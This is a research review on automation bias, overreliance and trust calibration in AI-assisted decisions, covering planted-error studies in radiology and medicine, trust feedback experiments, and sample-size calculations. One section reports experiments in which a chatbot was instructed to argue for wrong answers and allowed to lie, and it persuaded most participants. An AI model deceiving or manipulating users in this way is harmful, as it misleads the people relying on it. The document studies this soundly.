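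Wrong suggestions barely affected the ten advanced residents, whereas even very experienced radiologists did much worse with them in the 2023 experiment. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The residents read a written description of each image, so someone else had already identified the important features. The scoring was also lenient, since it grouped the five categories into three. The planted errors were large, which should have made them easier for a knowledgeable reader to notice.

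The results for malignant cases show why a baseline without AI is needed. Early-stage residents chose the wrong category 84% of the time when the AI's estimates were wrong, but also 56% of the time when the estimates were correct. Unless correct estimates made them worse, they would have been wrong at least 56% of the time without the AI, so the wrong estimates can account for at most 28 of the 84 percentage points. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of skill may explain part of these residents' difficulty.

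Residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave correct estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1. Early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3, so they had some sense that the wrong estimates were worse, but not enough to avoid being misled by them. Teaching them more about the signs of cancer might therefore help more than warning them to "be more sceptical".

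One of the paper's explanations for its results is inconsistent with its own numbers. The paper argues that trainees often classify a case correctly but then let the AI decide what to do. It reports that residents who saw a wrong estimate and chose the correct category still followed the AI in choosing a wrong next step 19.4% of the time, while a wrong category with a correct next step occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. But for wrong estimates, the paper's totals are 93 correct categories and 101 correct next steps out of 150. Correct next steps can outnumber correct categories only if a wrong category with a correct next step was more common than the opposite. If 19.4% of the 93 is 18 cases, at least 26 cases, or 17% of evaluations, must have had a wrong category and a correct next step. The main comparison between correct and wrong estimates doesn't depend on this explanation.

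### Doctors who could ignore the AI

In ordinary use, people can often choose whether to look at the AI's answer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial that gave doctors this choice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Besides their usual references, they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since replaced. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half saw ChatGPT's original recommendations, which contained no errors. The other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six.

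Three doctors marked the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors also reduced how often participants' preferred diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%. After adjustment, that difference was 18.3 points.

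These averages probably understate the effect of each error. If they cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the whole difference comes from the other three, where it would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the preferred diagnosis. NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on the doctors who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still.

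The assumption about the unaltered cases may be wrong, though. Doctors who spotted one error could have become suspicious of the remaining recommendations, including correct ones. Comparing the two groups on the unaltered cases alone would show whether the errors affected those cases too.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but it doesn't show whether the course made them less vulnerable. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to take the course before the test and others to take it afterwards.

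The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors who saw flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone. Sánchez's review classifies findings from simulated reading experiments, and from trials that lack the comparison they need, as a "signal" for further research. That label is fair for the trial's evidence on the size of the effect. The evidence that wrong advice influences trained doctors is stronger, because the trial randomly assigned doctors to the two kinds of advice and gave everyone the same cases.

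### Evidence with an unaided baseline

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers rated those scans unremarkable, the lowest level of suspicion.

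| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | −40.0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | −13.3 points |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 points |

Inexperienced readers were suspicious of 77% of these scans when the AI raised a false alarm and 37% without it, so the false alarms account for 40 percentage points. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings and is therefore imprecise, and a reader who became only slightly suspicious counts the same as one who was sure. The results still support the idea that experience protects people from wrong advice, and in this study they can't be explained by correct advice helping beginners more.

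Researchers can sometimes get a baseline without repeating every case. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a survey from 2022 and 2023 in which 572 American clinicians each diagnosed two patients without help. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see six more with or without AI. Two cases measure one clinician's ability only roughly, but the average across hundreds of clinicians can be precise. Researchers can compare that average with later results only if the first two cases are about as difficult as the rest, which they can ensure by varying which cases come first.

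*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice also reduced accuracy significantly below the no-advice baseline. It reports that correct advice made accurate decisions ten times as probable. This presumably refers to odds, since a probability can only increase tenfold if it starts at 10% or less. If someone is right half the time, multiplying the odds by ten raises her accuracy to about 91%.

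### The direction and size of the error

An AI can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and people may respond differently to each error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI failed to flag cancers. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that readers looked at the images less. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that false alarms harmed performance much less, and that only wrong suggestions changed how readers searched.

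One possible explanation is that an alarm gives the reader a specific place to check, while an all-clear gives her a reason to stop looking. But false alarms did influence inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study, as did suggestions of too high a category in the 2023 mammography experiment. Researchers should therefore plant both false alarms and false all-clears, and report the results separately. If they plant only false alarms, a group of experienced readers could seem unaffected by bad advice but still miss cancers that the AI misses.

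The percentage of people who follow planted errors also depends partly on how easy the errors are to notice, which the researchers choose. Almost anyone would catch an AI calling an obvious tumour harmless, but nobody could be expected to catch an error about a feature too faint to see.

Before an experiment, researchers could ask a few specialists to find the planted errors, giving them plenty of time. If the specialists can't find an error, it makes little sense to criticise participants for missing it. Researchers could also take wrong answers from a real system and show them alongside correct answers to the same cases. When researchers write the errors themselves, they may leave clues that a real system would not, such as a conclusion that doesn't match the reasons given for it, or make the errors more persuasive than a real system's.

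Planted errors are also usually far more frequent than real ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with six readers in which the AI was wrong 30% of the time and half the cases were malignant. The results were presented as evidence of how wrong advice affects people, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

### Deception, debriefing and patients

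Studies that plant errors in an AI's advice usually require some deception. If researchers told participants which answers were wrong, they couldn't test whether people notice the errors. Even a general warning that some answers are deliberately wrong could make people check more carefully than they normally would. But this deception means that participants can't give fully informed consent.

A reasonable compromise is to tell people beforehand that the AI may make mistakes and that the researchers will explain the full purpose of the study at the end. The first statement is true of every AI system, and many chatbots already display a similar warning. Participants then agree to some secrecy without learning where the errors are. Researchers could also test whether the secrecy is necessary by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that some errors are deliberate. If both halves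 follow wrong advice about equally often, later studies can disclose the deliberate errors.

Using a real system's own mistakes avoids most of the deception. Cusacovich and colleagues told doctors which assistant they were testing and that some consultations would take place without it, and did not have to invent wrong suggestions. However, this gave them less control over when the errors occurred.

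After a study with planted errors, researchers should tell each participant which answers were wrong, give the correct ones and explain why they used deception. This debriefing is especially important for trainees, who might otherwise apply a false rule to a patient, but it is also important when members of the public receive wrong advice about health or money. Telling participants only that "some of the advice was wrong" isn't enough, because they won't know which parts to forget.

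Anonymous online studies make debriefing harder. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and collected answers through an anonymous online form. Researchers who use this method can't contact participants later, so they have to put the corrections on the last page, and people who leave early never see them. Researchers could show the correct answer after every case, but participants would then learn how often the AI was wrong, which would affect how they treated its later advice. After the study closes, researchers could also send the full list of corrections to everyone who was invited.

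Participants may also be embarrassed to learn how often they followed bad advice, and doctors may worry about their employers finding out. Researchers can reduce the risk by reporting only group results and letting people withdraw their answers after the debriefing. But in a study of 20 residents, even a breakdown by hospital and year of training could identify someone.

The strongest ethical limit is that researchers can't justify planting a false all-clear in the records of a patient awaiting a diagnosis, however much the hospital might learn from it. Dratsch and colleagues used mammograms taken between 2017 and 2019, and the trial in Pakistan and the experiment with radiology residents used fictional patients, so participants' mistakes in these three studies couldn't affect anyone's treatment.

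The participants presumably also knew this, and may have checked less carefully as a result. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making people feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. Researchers can restore some of that accountability without involving patients, for example by paying for correct diagnoses or by asking doctors to defend their decisions to a senior colleague.

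## Does trust follow an AI system's record of success and failure?

Planted errors show how people respond to individual wrong answers. People who use an AI system repeatedly can also judge it by its track record. Experiments find that when people learn which answers were right, they at least roughly follow this record, relying more on a system that has usually been right and less on one that has often been wrong. When they don't find out, a chatbot that is always wrong can persuade them as often as one that is always right.

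### How to vary a track record

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to systems with different fixed accuracies, then compare how much each group relies on the next answer. They can also let a system succeed several times before its first failure, or make its accuracy rise or fall gradually. Tracking how trust changes in response requires repeated measurements, but according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most earlier studies gave people a single questionnaire at the end.

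How much a record should change someone's trust depends on what she already knows. If a newcomer considers every level of accuracy equally likely and then sees *s* right answers out of *n*, she should expect the next one to be right with probability (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). A regular user of similar systems might treat her past experience as equivalent to 20 answers, 16 of them right, and add the new answers to those counts.

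| Record over four answers | Newcomer expects | Regular user expects |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 83% | 83% |
| Two right | 50% | 75% |
| None right | 17% | 67% |

Four errors in a row should sharply lower a new user's trust, but only moderately lower the trust of a regular user who thinks her earlier experience applies to this system. We therefore can't tell from a small change in reliance alone whether someone has ignored the evidence.

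### The same record with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's track record in four experiments. They preregistered (recorded in advance) their hypotheses and planned analyses.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they judged whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

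The advisor in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In Experiments 1 and 2, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched answers.

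The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation. The 128 students in Experiment 2 did not.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Switched in the fifth, with feedback | Switched in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the always-right and always-wrong advisors differed significantly from each other in statistical terms, but neither differed significantly from the advisor that was sometimes right. Without feedback, an advisor's record made almost no difference.

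In the fifth conversation, 61% of people took the advice of an advisor they knew had been wrong four times, but this was partly due to the choice of question. Participants were very unsure of their original answer. Their average confidence was 21% on a scale where the researchers treated zero as a pure guess, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the fourth conversation, which concerned an answer people were confident in, only 35% of those the always-wrong advisor disagreed with took its advice.

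The regular user in the earlier example might have a good reason to switch to the advisor's answer if her own has a 60% chance of being right and she still expects the advisor to be right 67% of the time. The newcomer has no such reason. An advisor that is always wrong about two-choice questions is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite of what it recommends.

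### A stronger test of feedback

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in more than whether they received feedback. Both experiments also ended with a question that people felt unsure about, and people who are nearly guessing may follow almost any advice.

Experiment 3 dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have an advisor that was right or wrong in all of the first four rounds. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer on this question, and the researchers estimated that about 3% of people would switch by chance.

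They also gave half of the participants a one-line hint instead of the conversation. The hint stated the supposedly correct answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many people gave up their right answer.

| Format | Feedback, always right before | Feedback, always wrong before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
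| One-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

In conversations with feedback, a perfect record made the advisor 46 percentage points more persuasive. Without feedback, the always-wrong advisor was slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With groups this size, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so a good record might have made the advisor up to 10 points more persuasive even without feedback. We can be confident that feedback matters a great deal, but people may also learn something without it.

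Feedback also showed participants their own mistakes. By design, their original answers to two of the first four questions were wrong, though they had been confident in them. Learning this gave them reason to doubt their next confident answer, whatever they thought of the advisor. This may partly explain why an always-right advisor persuaded 67% of people with feedback and only 38% without it. It doesn't undermine the comparison between the two advisors with feedback, because both groups had the same experience.

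Participants who followed the advisor into a wrong answer were not necessarily foolish. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An advisor that had been right four times out of four would have looked more reliable than their own judgment, and they couldn't know that the researchers had programmed it to mislead them in the fifth round.

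### Is it the record or the argument?

A track record could affect persuasion because people learn that the advisor's answers tend to be right, or because it helps the advisor build a relationship with them over several conversations. The one-line hints separate these explanations because they give the advisor little chance to build a relationship.

With feedback, a good record made the hints more persuasive too. The increase was 19 percentage points, compared with 46 in conversation, but whether the effect was smaller depends on the scale. These percentages imply that a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about five for hints and about eight for conversations, and the two effects did not differ significantly in the main analysis. People may therefore use a chatbot's record much as they would use a thermometer's, while its arguments persuade them separately.

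Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants recruited online. Everyone received feedback. In the first four conversations, the advisor was right either every time or half the time. The table shows how many people switched in the fifth.

| Advisor | Always right before | Right half the time before |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

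A perfect record significantly helped the language model but not the human advisors. However, participants did not always know which kind of advisor they had, and 53% of those with a human advisor thought they were talking to an AI. The difference therefore doesn't show that people judge machines by their results but forgive other people's mistakes.

The quality of the explanations is a more likely reason. The human advisors wrote messages about a quarter as long as the model's and argued against their own original answers 48% of the time. In 35% of the conversations where they defended a true answer, they also made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may give little credit to someone who reaches the right answer with reasoning like this. A physics teacher with the same record might have gained as much trust as the model did.

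Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. The evidence is mixed. In first conversations, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. In the fifth, after four right answers, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. But the 83% combines the group whose model was always right with the group whose model was right half the time. By design, the model argued for the truth in about three quarters of the first conversations but only half of the fifth ones, which presumably made people harder to persuade in the fifth.

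The researchers also compared the fifth conversation with first conversations in which the model argued for the truth only half the time. The model persuaded 74% of people in those first conversations, compared with 90% after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. The gain from a good record (16 percentage points) was almost as large as the loss from a mixed one (19 points). This comparison was not planned and the gain was only just significant, so this is only weak evidence that a good record can increase trust in a chatbot as well as preserve it.

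### Noticing errors without acting on them

The advisors' errors were partly reflected in how people rated them, but not in how often people were persuaded. At the end of Experiment 2, students who had received no feedback rated, from 1 to 7, how often the advisor had said incorrect things. They gave the always-right advisor 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, although both persuaded about nine in ten people in the final conversation. In Experiment 3, people who received no feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as more deceptive and less persuasive, even though it persuaded them at least as often.

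Participants also resisted some false claims as they heard them. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. The hints showed no such difference, so people must have been reacting to something in the discussion. But this resistance did not make them warier of the chatbot in the final round. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

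Ratings and behaviour differed in another way when participants received feedback. In Experiment 1, people gave the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, though 61% had just adopted its answer. Timing may explain some of this gap, because participants gave their ratings after learning whether the advisor's fifth answer was right. Asking for the same rating just before the fifth conversation would help test this.

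In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) looked for similar gaps in six earlier studies. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors and measured what they did next. In that study, reliance fell less than trust ratings. This is consistent with the weak link between ratings and behaviour in other research, but the review is small and was not meant to be comprehensive.

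### How far the chatbot experiments go

Jones and colleagues instructed their chatbot to persuade people, so it is a poor model of a system that makes accidental errors. An ordinary assistant might express doubt, or give in when a user objects. Their chatbot gave in during only 4% of conversations, where it persuaded just 8% of the people who disagreed with it. The results are more directly relevant to a system designed to mislead its users. Participants were bad at recognising that the chatbot had been set up to mislead them, and thought accidental errors about as likely as deliberate instructions to mislead.

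The finding that people don't learn without feedback also comes entirely from psychology students at one American university. The older online sample in Experiment 4 always received feedback. None of the experiments paid people for correct answers, so participants may have had little reason to keep track of the advisor's mistakes.

Four conversations are also a short record. A system that is right 80% of the time will give four right answers in a row 41% of the time, so participants could hardly have distinguished it from a perfect one. The experiments tested very large differences in accuracy, and someone who uses a chatbot for months might learn to detect smaller ones.

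The design may also have removed a clue that people normally use to judge advisors. People who know a subject well can check whether an advisor agrees with them. In these experiments, half of the confident answers that participants discussed were wrong, and every advisor agreed with half of their answers, so participants could not use agreement to judge an advisor's accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which people did learn, without feedback, how good their advisors were. Researchers could test this explanation by including enough questions that participants can answer correctly.

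### Do people abandon algorithms that make mistakes?

People who keep following a chatbot after four known errors seem to contradict one of the best-known findings in this field. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to use a statistical model after seeing its results, even if they had seen it outperform a person.

In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. The researchers had built a model that made the same predictions from the same information. They randomly assigned participants to see how the model's predictions for 15 students turned out, to make their own predictions and see how those turned out, to do both, or to do neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more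 students.

The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions, but those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither its results nor their own, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

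Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect when people chose between the model and another participant. They also found it in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They ran the airline study with 410 people and then repeated it with 1,036, because similar earlier studies had produced weaker results. Among people who had seen the model outperform them, the effect was significant only in the larger study.

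Participants may have been right to lose confidence in the model. In the first study, its predictions were off by an average of about 22 percentile points, and people who had never seen it perform may have expected too much of it. Seeing its errors could have made their trust better calibrated. Participants erred when they chose an even less accurate forecaster instead. To choose well, people need a realistic view of both the model and the alternative.

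Later research has found ways to reduce this aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven preregistered studies and found that people often assume algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Telling participants about an algorithm's ability to learn made them less likely to avoid it.

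*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust generally rose as repeated feedback showed people that an AI's predictions were accurate. Trust fell temporarily after people followed the AI when their own judgment would have been better, and their next prediction tended to be worse. This comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that algorithm aversion may be a temporary response to particular errors, even as trust rises overall.

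Researchers can also mistake differences between people for a response to errors. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, participants changed their estimates in 10.7% of cases just after an obvious AI mistake and in 22.0% of other cases. The lower rate does not necessarily reflect lost trust, because the researchers classified a mistake as obvious partly when the participant was nearly certain and barely responded to the AI. These cases therefore came disproportionately from people who rarely changed their minds. Adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations reduced the gap to 0.7 percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

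The findings on algorithms and chatbots are easier to reconcile if we consider what people had to decide. Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster before seeing its next predictions and had to accept them. People who talked to the chatbot heard its argument on each question before deciding, and a persuasive argument can outweigh a bad record. When the AI gave only a hint, and participants knew that its previous four hints had been wrong, only 6% followed it. That was a sensible response rather than aversion, because they had no good reason to follow another hint.

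### When accuracy changes

Trust often falls sharply after a first failure. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, people rated their trust in the signals that an automated vehicle displays to pedestrians. The average rating rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after they saw the signals work, then fell below its starting level, to 4.04, after malfunctions.

Trust can recover quickly after a failure. *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study with groups of 20, found that trust fell after the automation first failed. Trust was already rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended, and it kept rising while the system worked.

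These drivers' trust might have recovered even without the system's renewed success. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants' trust in a robot that helps people to bathe fell when it started making errors, then returned almost to its original level while the errors continued. The participants may have got used to the errors or decided that they were harmless. Researchers can test whether renewed success contributes to the recovery by randomly assigning some people to a system that improves after its first failure and others to one that keeps failing.

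The evidence on slower changes is less encouraging. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the main colour in an image over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated system. Trust fell in one group as the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, but it also fell in another group as accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, trust rose as accuracy rose from 70% to 100%.

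Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to restore once people have used a system with low accuracy. They recommend that people start using automation only when it is accurate enough.

This advice is sensible, but the results could have occurred even if early errors had no special effect. Suppose a participant initially expects 80% accuracy, as firmly as if she had already seen 80 right answers out of 100, and gives every new answer equal weight. If accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, she sees 225 right answers and ends up expecting (80 + 225) ÷ 400, or 76%. If it rises from 70% to 100%, she sees 255 right answers and ends up expecting 84%. Her trust falls in the first case and rises in the second, as participants' trust did in the experiments.

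She still trusts the improved system far too little, since it no longer makes mistakes. This is because she gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. Comparing this group with the one whose system became less accurate can test this explanation. She would also see 225 right answers in that group, so her trust would end at the same 76%. If real participants end up trusting the improving system less than the deteriorating one, they must be giving their early experience more weight than their later experience.

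Researchers need frequent ratings to compare trust at the same level of accuracy when accuracy is rising and when it is falling. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* used the same range of accuracies, changed the accuracy by ten points every 50 trials and asked people to rate their trust every ten trials.

Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the system's accuracy had more influence on trust as people's confidence in their own ability increased. This may be because people who can see the right colour for themselves can tell without feedback when the system is wrong. That may also explain why accuracy affected trust more here than in the chatbot conversations without feedback, where the questions were much harder.

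### Repairing trust after a failure

If trust falls after a failure, a system might offer an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial to restore it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a review of all four that found mixed results, and an experiment in which none restored trust to its original level after repeated failures.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested how an apology from a four-legged robot affected people's trust in it. Thirty people worked with the robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it reported how many bricks remained in storage. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire four times during each task.

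Trust rose after the robot succeeded and dropped sharply after it failed. The apology restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. For example, if someone's trust had fallen from 6 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, a 44% recovery would raise it to 4.6.

These percentages compare the same people's ratings before and after the apology. Part of the recovery might have happened without the apology, as trust in the bathing robot recovered while it was still making errors. To isolate the apology's effect, researchers would need a comparison group for whom the robot fails in the same way and says nothing. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally prefer chatbot apologies that explain the mistake, and it recommends adding a no-apology condition to future research.

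Successfully repairing trust isn't always desirable, because a robot can apologise without counting bricks any more accurately. Naderi and colleagues found that most of the recovery in trust came from questions about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. This is reassuring because the apology gave people no evidence that the robot had become more competent.

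Some explanations give people information about a system's future performance. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one of the robot's messages blamed a delivery error on a smudged camera and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens. People should trust the robot more if this message is true, but if it is false, it creates excessive trust. Researchers could test whether people can tell the difference by independently varying whether the robot gives this explanation and whether its later deliveries improve. A good strategy for repairing trust would increase people's reliance on the robot only if its deliveries have improved.

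## How can excessive trust be measured when the system is rarely wrong?

In the experiments on failure and repair, researchers could make a system fail as often as they liked. In ordinary use, an accurate system makes few errors, so researchers have few chances to observe overreliance. If a system is right 98% of the time, someone who accepts every answer and someone who catches every mistake will make the same decision in 98 cases out of 100.

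Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance will matter more as systems make fewer mistakes, because errors will be harder to spot among convincing answers and people will still have to oversee the systems for legal and social reasons.

### How many errors a study needs

Suppose people accept half of a system's wrong answers, and researchers want to estimate that rate to within five percentage points either way. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of times that participants have to encounter an error:

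encounters = 1.96² × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

Suppose a study needs to observe 384 responses to wrong answers, and each participant sees 20 cases. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the average participant sees 0.4 errors, so the study needs 960 people, about two-thirds of whom will see no errors. If the researchers make 30% of the answers wrong, each person sees six errors and 64 people are enough.

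The figure of 64 people is too low, because it was calculated as if each person's six decisions came from six different people. Some people check more carefully than others, so one person's decisions tend to be similar. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.2, someone who accepts one error has a 60% chance of accepting another, compared with 40% for someone who rejects the first. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of encounters by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *r* is the correlation. With six errors each, this doubles the sample to 128 people.

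| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors per person in 20 cases | People needed if decisions are independent | People needed if the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 on average | 960 | about 1,030 |
| 5% | 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 10% | 2 | 192 | about 230 |
| 30% | 6 | 64 | 128 |

Showing each person more errors helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.2, the study would need about 77 people even if each saw hundreds of errors.

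Comparing two versions of a system takes even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, researchers need about 390 independent encounters with errors in each group. At a 2% error rate, that requires about 1,950 people.

### People miss errors more often when they are rare

Planting many errors reduces the number of participants a study needs, but it may also change their behaviour. Psychologists have found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, a pattern called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked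 for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells, although the researchers had told them the 10% figure in advance.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that as targets become rarer, people become less willing to report seeing one. They find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms, and they look at fewer objects in each image.

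A wrong answer from an accurate AI is also a rare target. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people overlook such errors more often as the AI improves. Participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes in 120 images. A simulated AI drew a box around any shape it supposedly identified as a T. The main experiment, with 208 people, varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%. A false alarm was a box around the wrong shape in an image without a T, so participants could catch it by looking only inside the box. The AI could also miss a T, and then they had to search the whole image.

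| AI's accuracy | False alarms that people caught | Missed targets that people found |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

People caught significantly fewer false alarms when the AI was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. Matzen and colleagues conclude that accuracy had little or no effect on how many missed targets people found. The fall from 67% to 52% in the table is large, but it is close to what chance could produce, because each person saw only four missed targets at 90% accuracy. False alarms were also scarce when the AI was accurate, with each participant seeing just two at 95% accuracy, compared with 20 at 50%, so the experiment had few errors from which to measure excessive trust.

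In a separate experiment, people without the AI found about 74% of the targets. Those who had the AI therefore seem to have searched less thoroughly when no box appeared. This comparison probably understates the effect, because the people with the AI had a better record on the survey website.

People can overlook a larger share of a more accurate AI's errors and still perform better with it. At 70% accuracy, people overlooked about four of the 12 targets that the AI missed. At 90% accuracy, they overlooked about two of four and got more answers right overall. Checking less is partly a sensible response to an AI that makes fewer errors.

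Three further experiments, with less carefully selected participants, gave mixed results. In two of them, people caught more false alarms from a more accurate AI, the opposite of the prevalence effect. The evidence that people overlook AI errors because the errors are rare is therefore weaker than the evidence that people miss rare targets in general. But it is strong enough that researchers shouldn't assume a result from a study with a 30% error rate also holds at 2%.

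Frequent errors can also affect people's opinions of a system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI's performance lower when it failed to detect people in more of the images.

Participants' beliefs about the error rate may matter as much as the rate itself. When the 50% accurate AI was wrong, participants who had overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer in 67% of cases, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. Overconfidence in the AI may have made the first group careless. However, participants gave their estimates at the end and received no feedback, so that group may have overestimated the AI's accuracy because they hadn't noticed its errors.

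### Planted errors and the system's own

Matzen and colleagues simulated the AI because the cases a real system gets wrong may differ systematically from the ones it gets right. For example, the cases it gets wrong may also be harder for people.

Simulating the system gives researchers enough errors to study, but those errors may not fall on the same kinds of cases as the real system's. When researchers spread errors evenly across cases, many fall on easy ones, where people can notice them easily. If the real system fails mostly where people also struggle, the experiment will underestimate how many of the real system's errors people accept. It can also overestimate this, because some systems make mistakes on cases that any human would get right.

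An error's size is a poor guide to how easily people will notice it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an algorithm's predictions of other people's performance. They adjusted 64% of the predictions with smaller errors and 60% of those that were furthest from the truth. Presumably they had no good way of telling which predictions were far off, because they didn't know roughly what the right numbers should be.

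Some researchers plant errors that imitate the mistakes language models make. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a chatbot whose answers contained misinformation modelled on invented facts and outdated knowledge. This let the researchers control where each error appeared while keeping it plausible.

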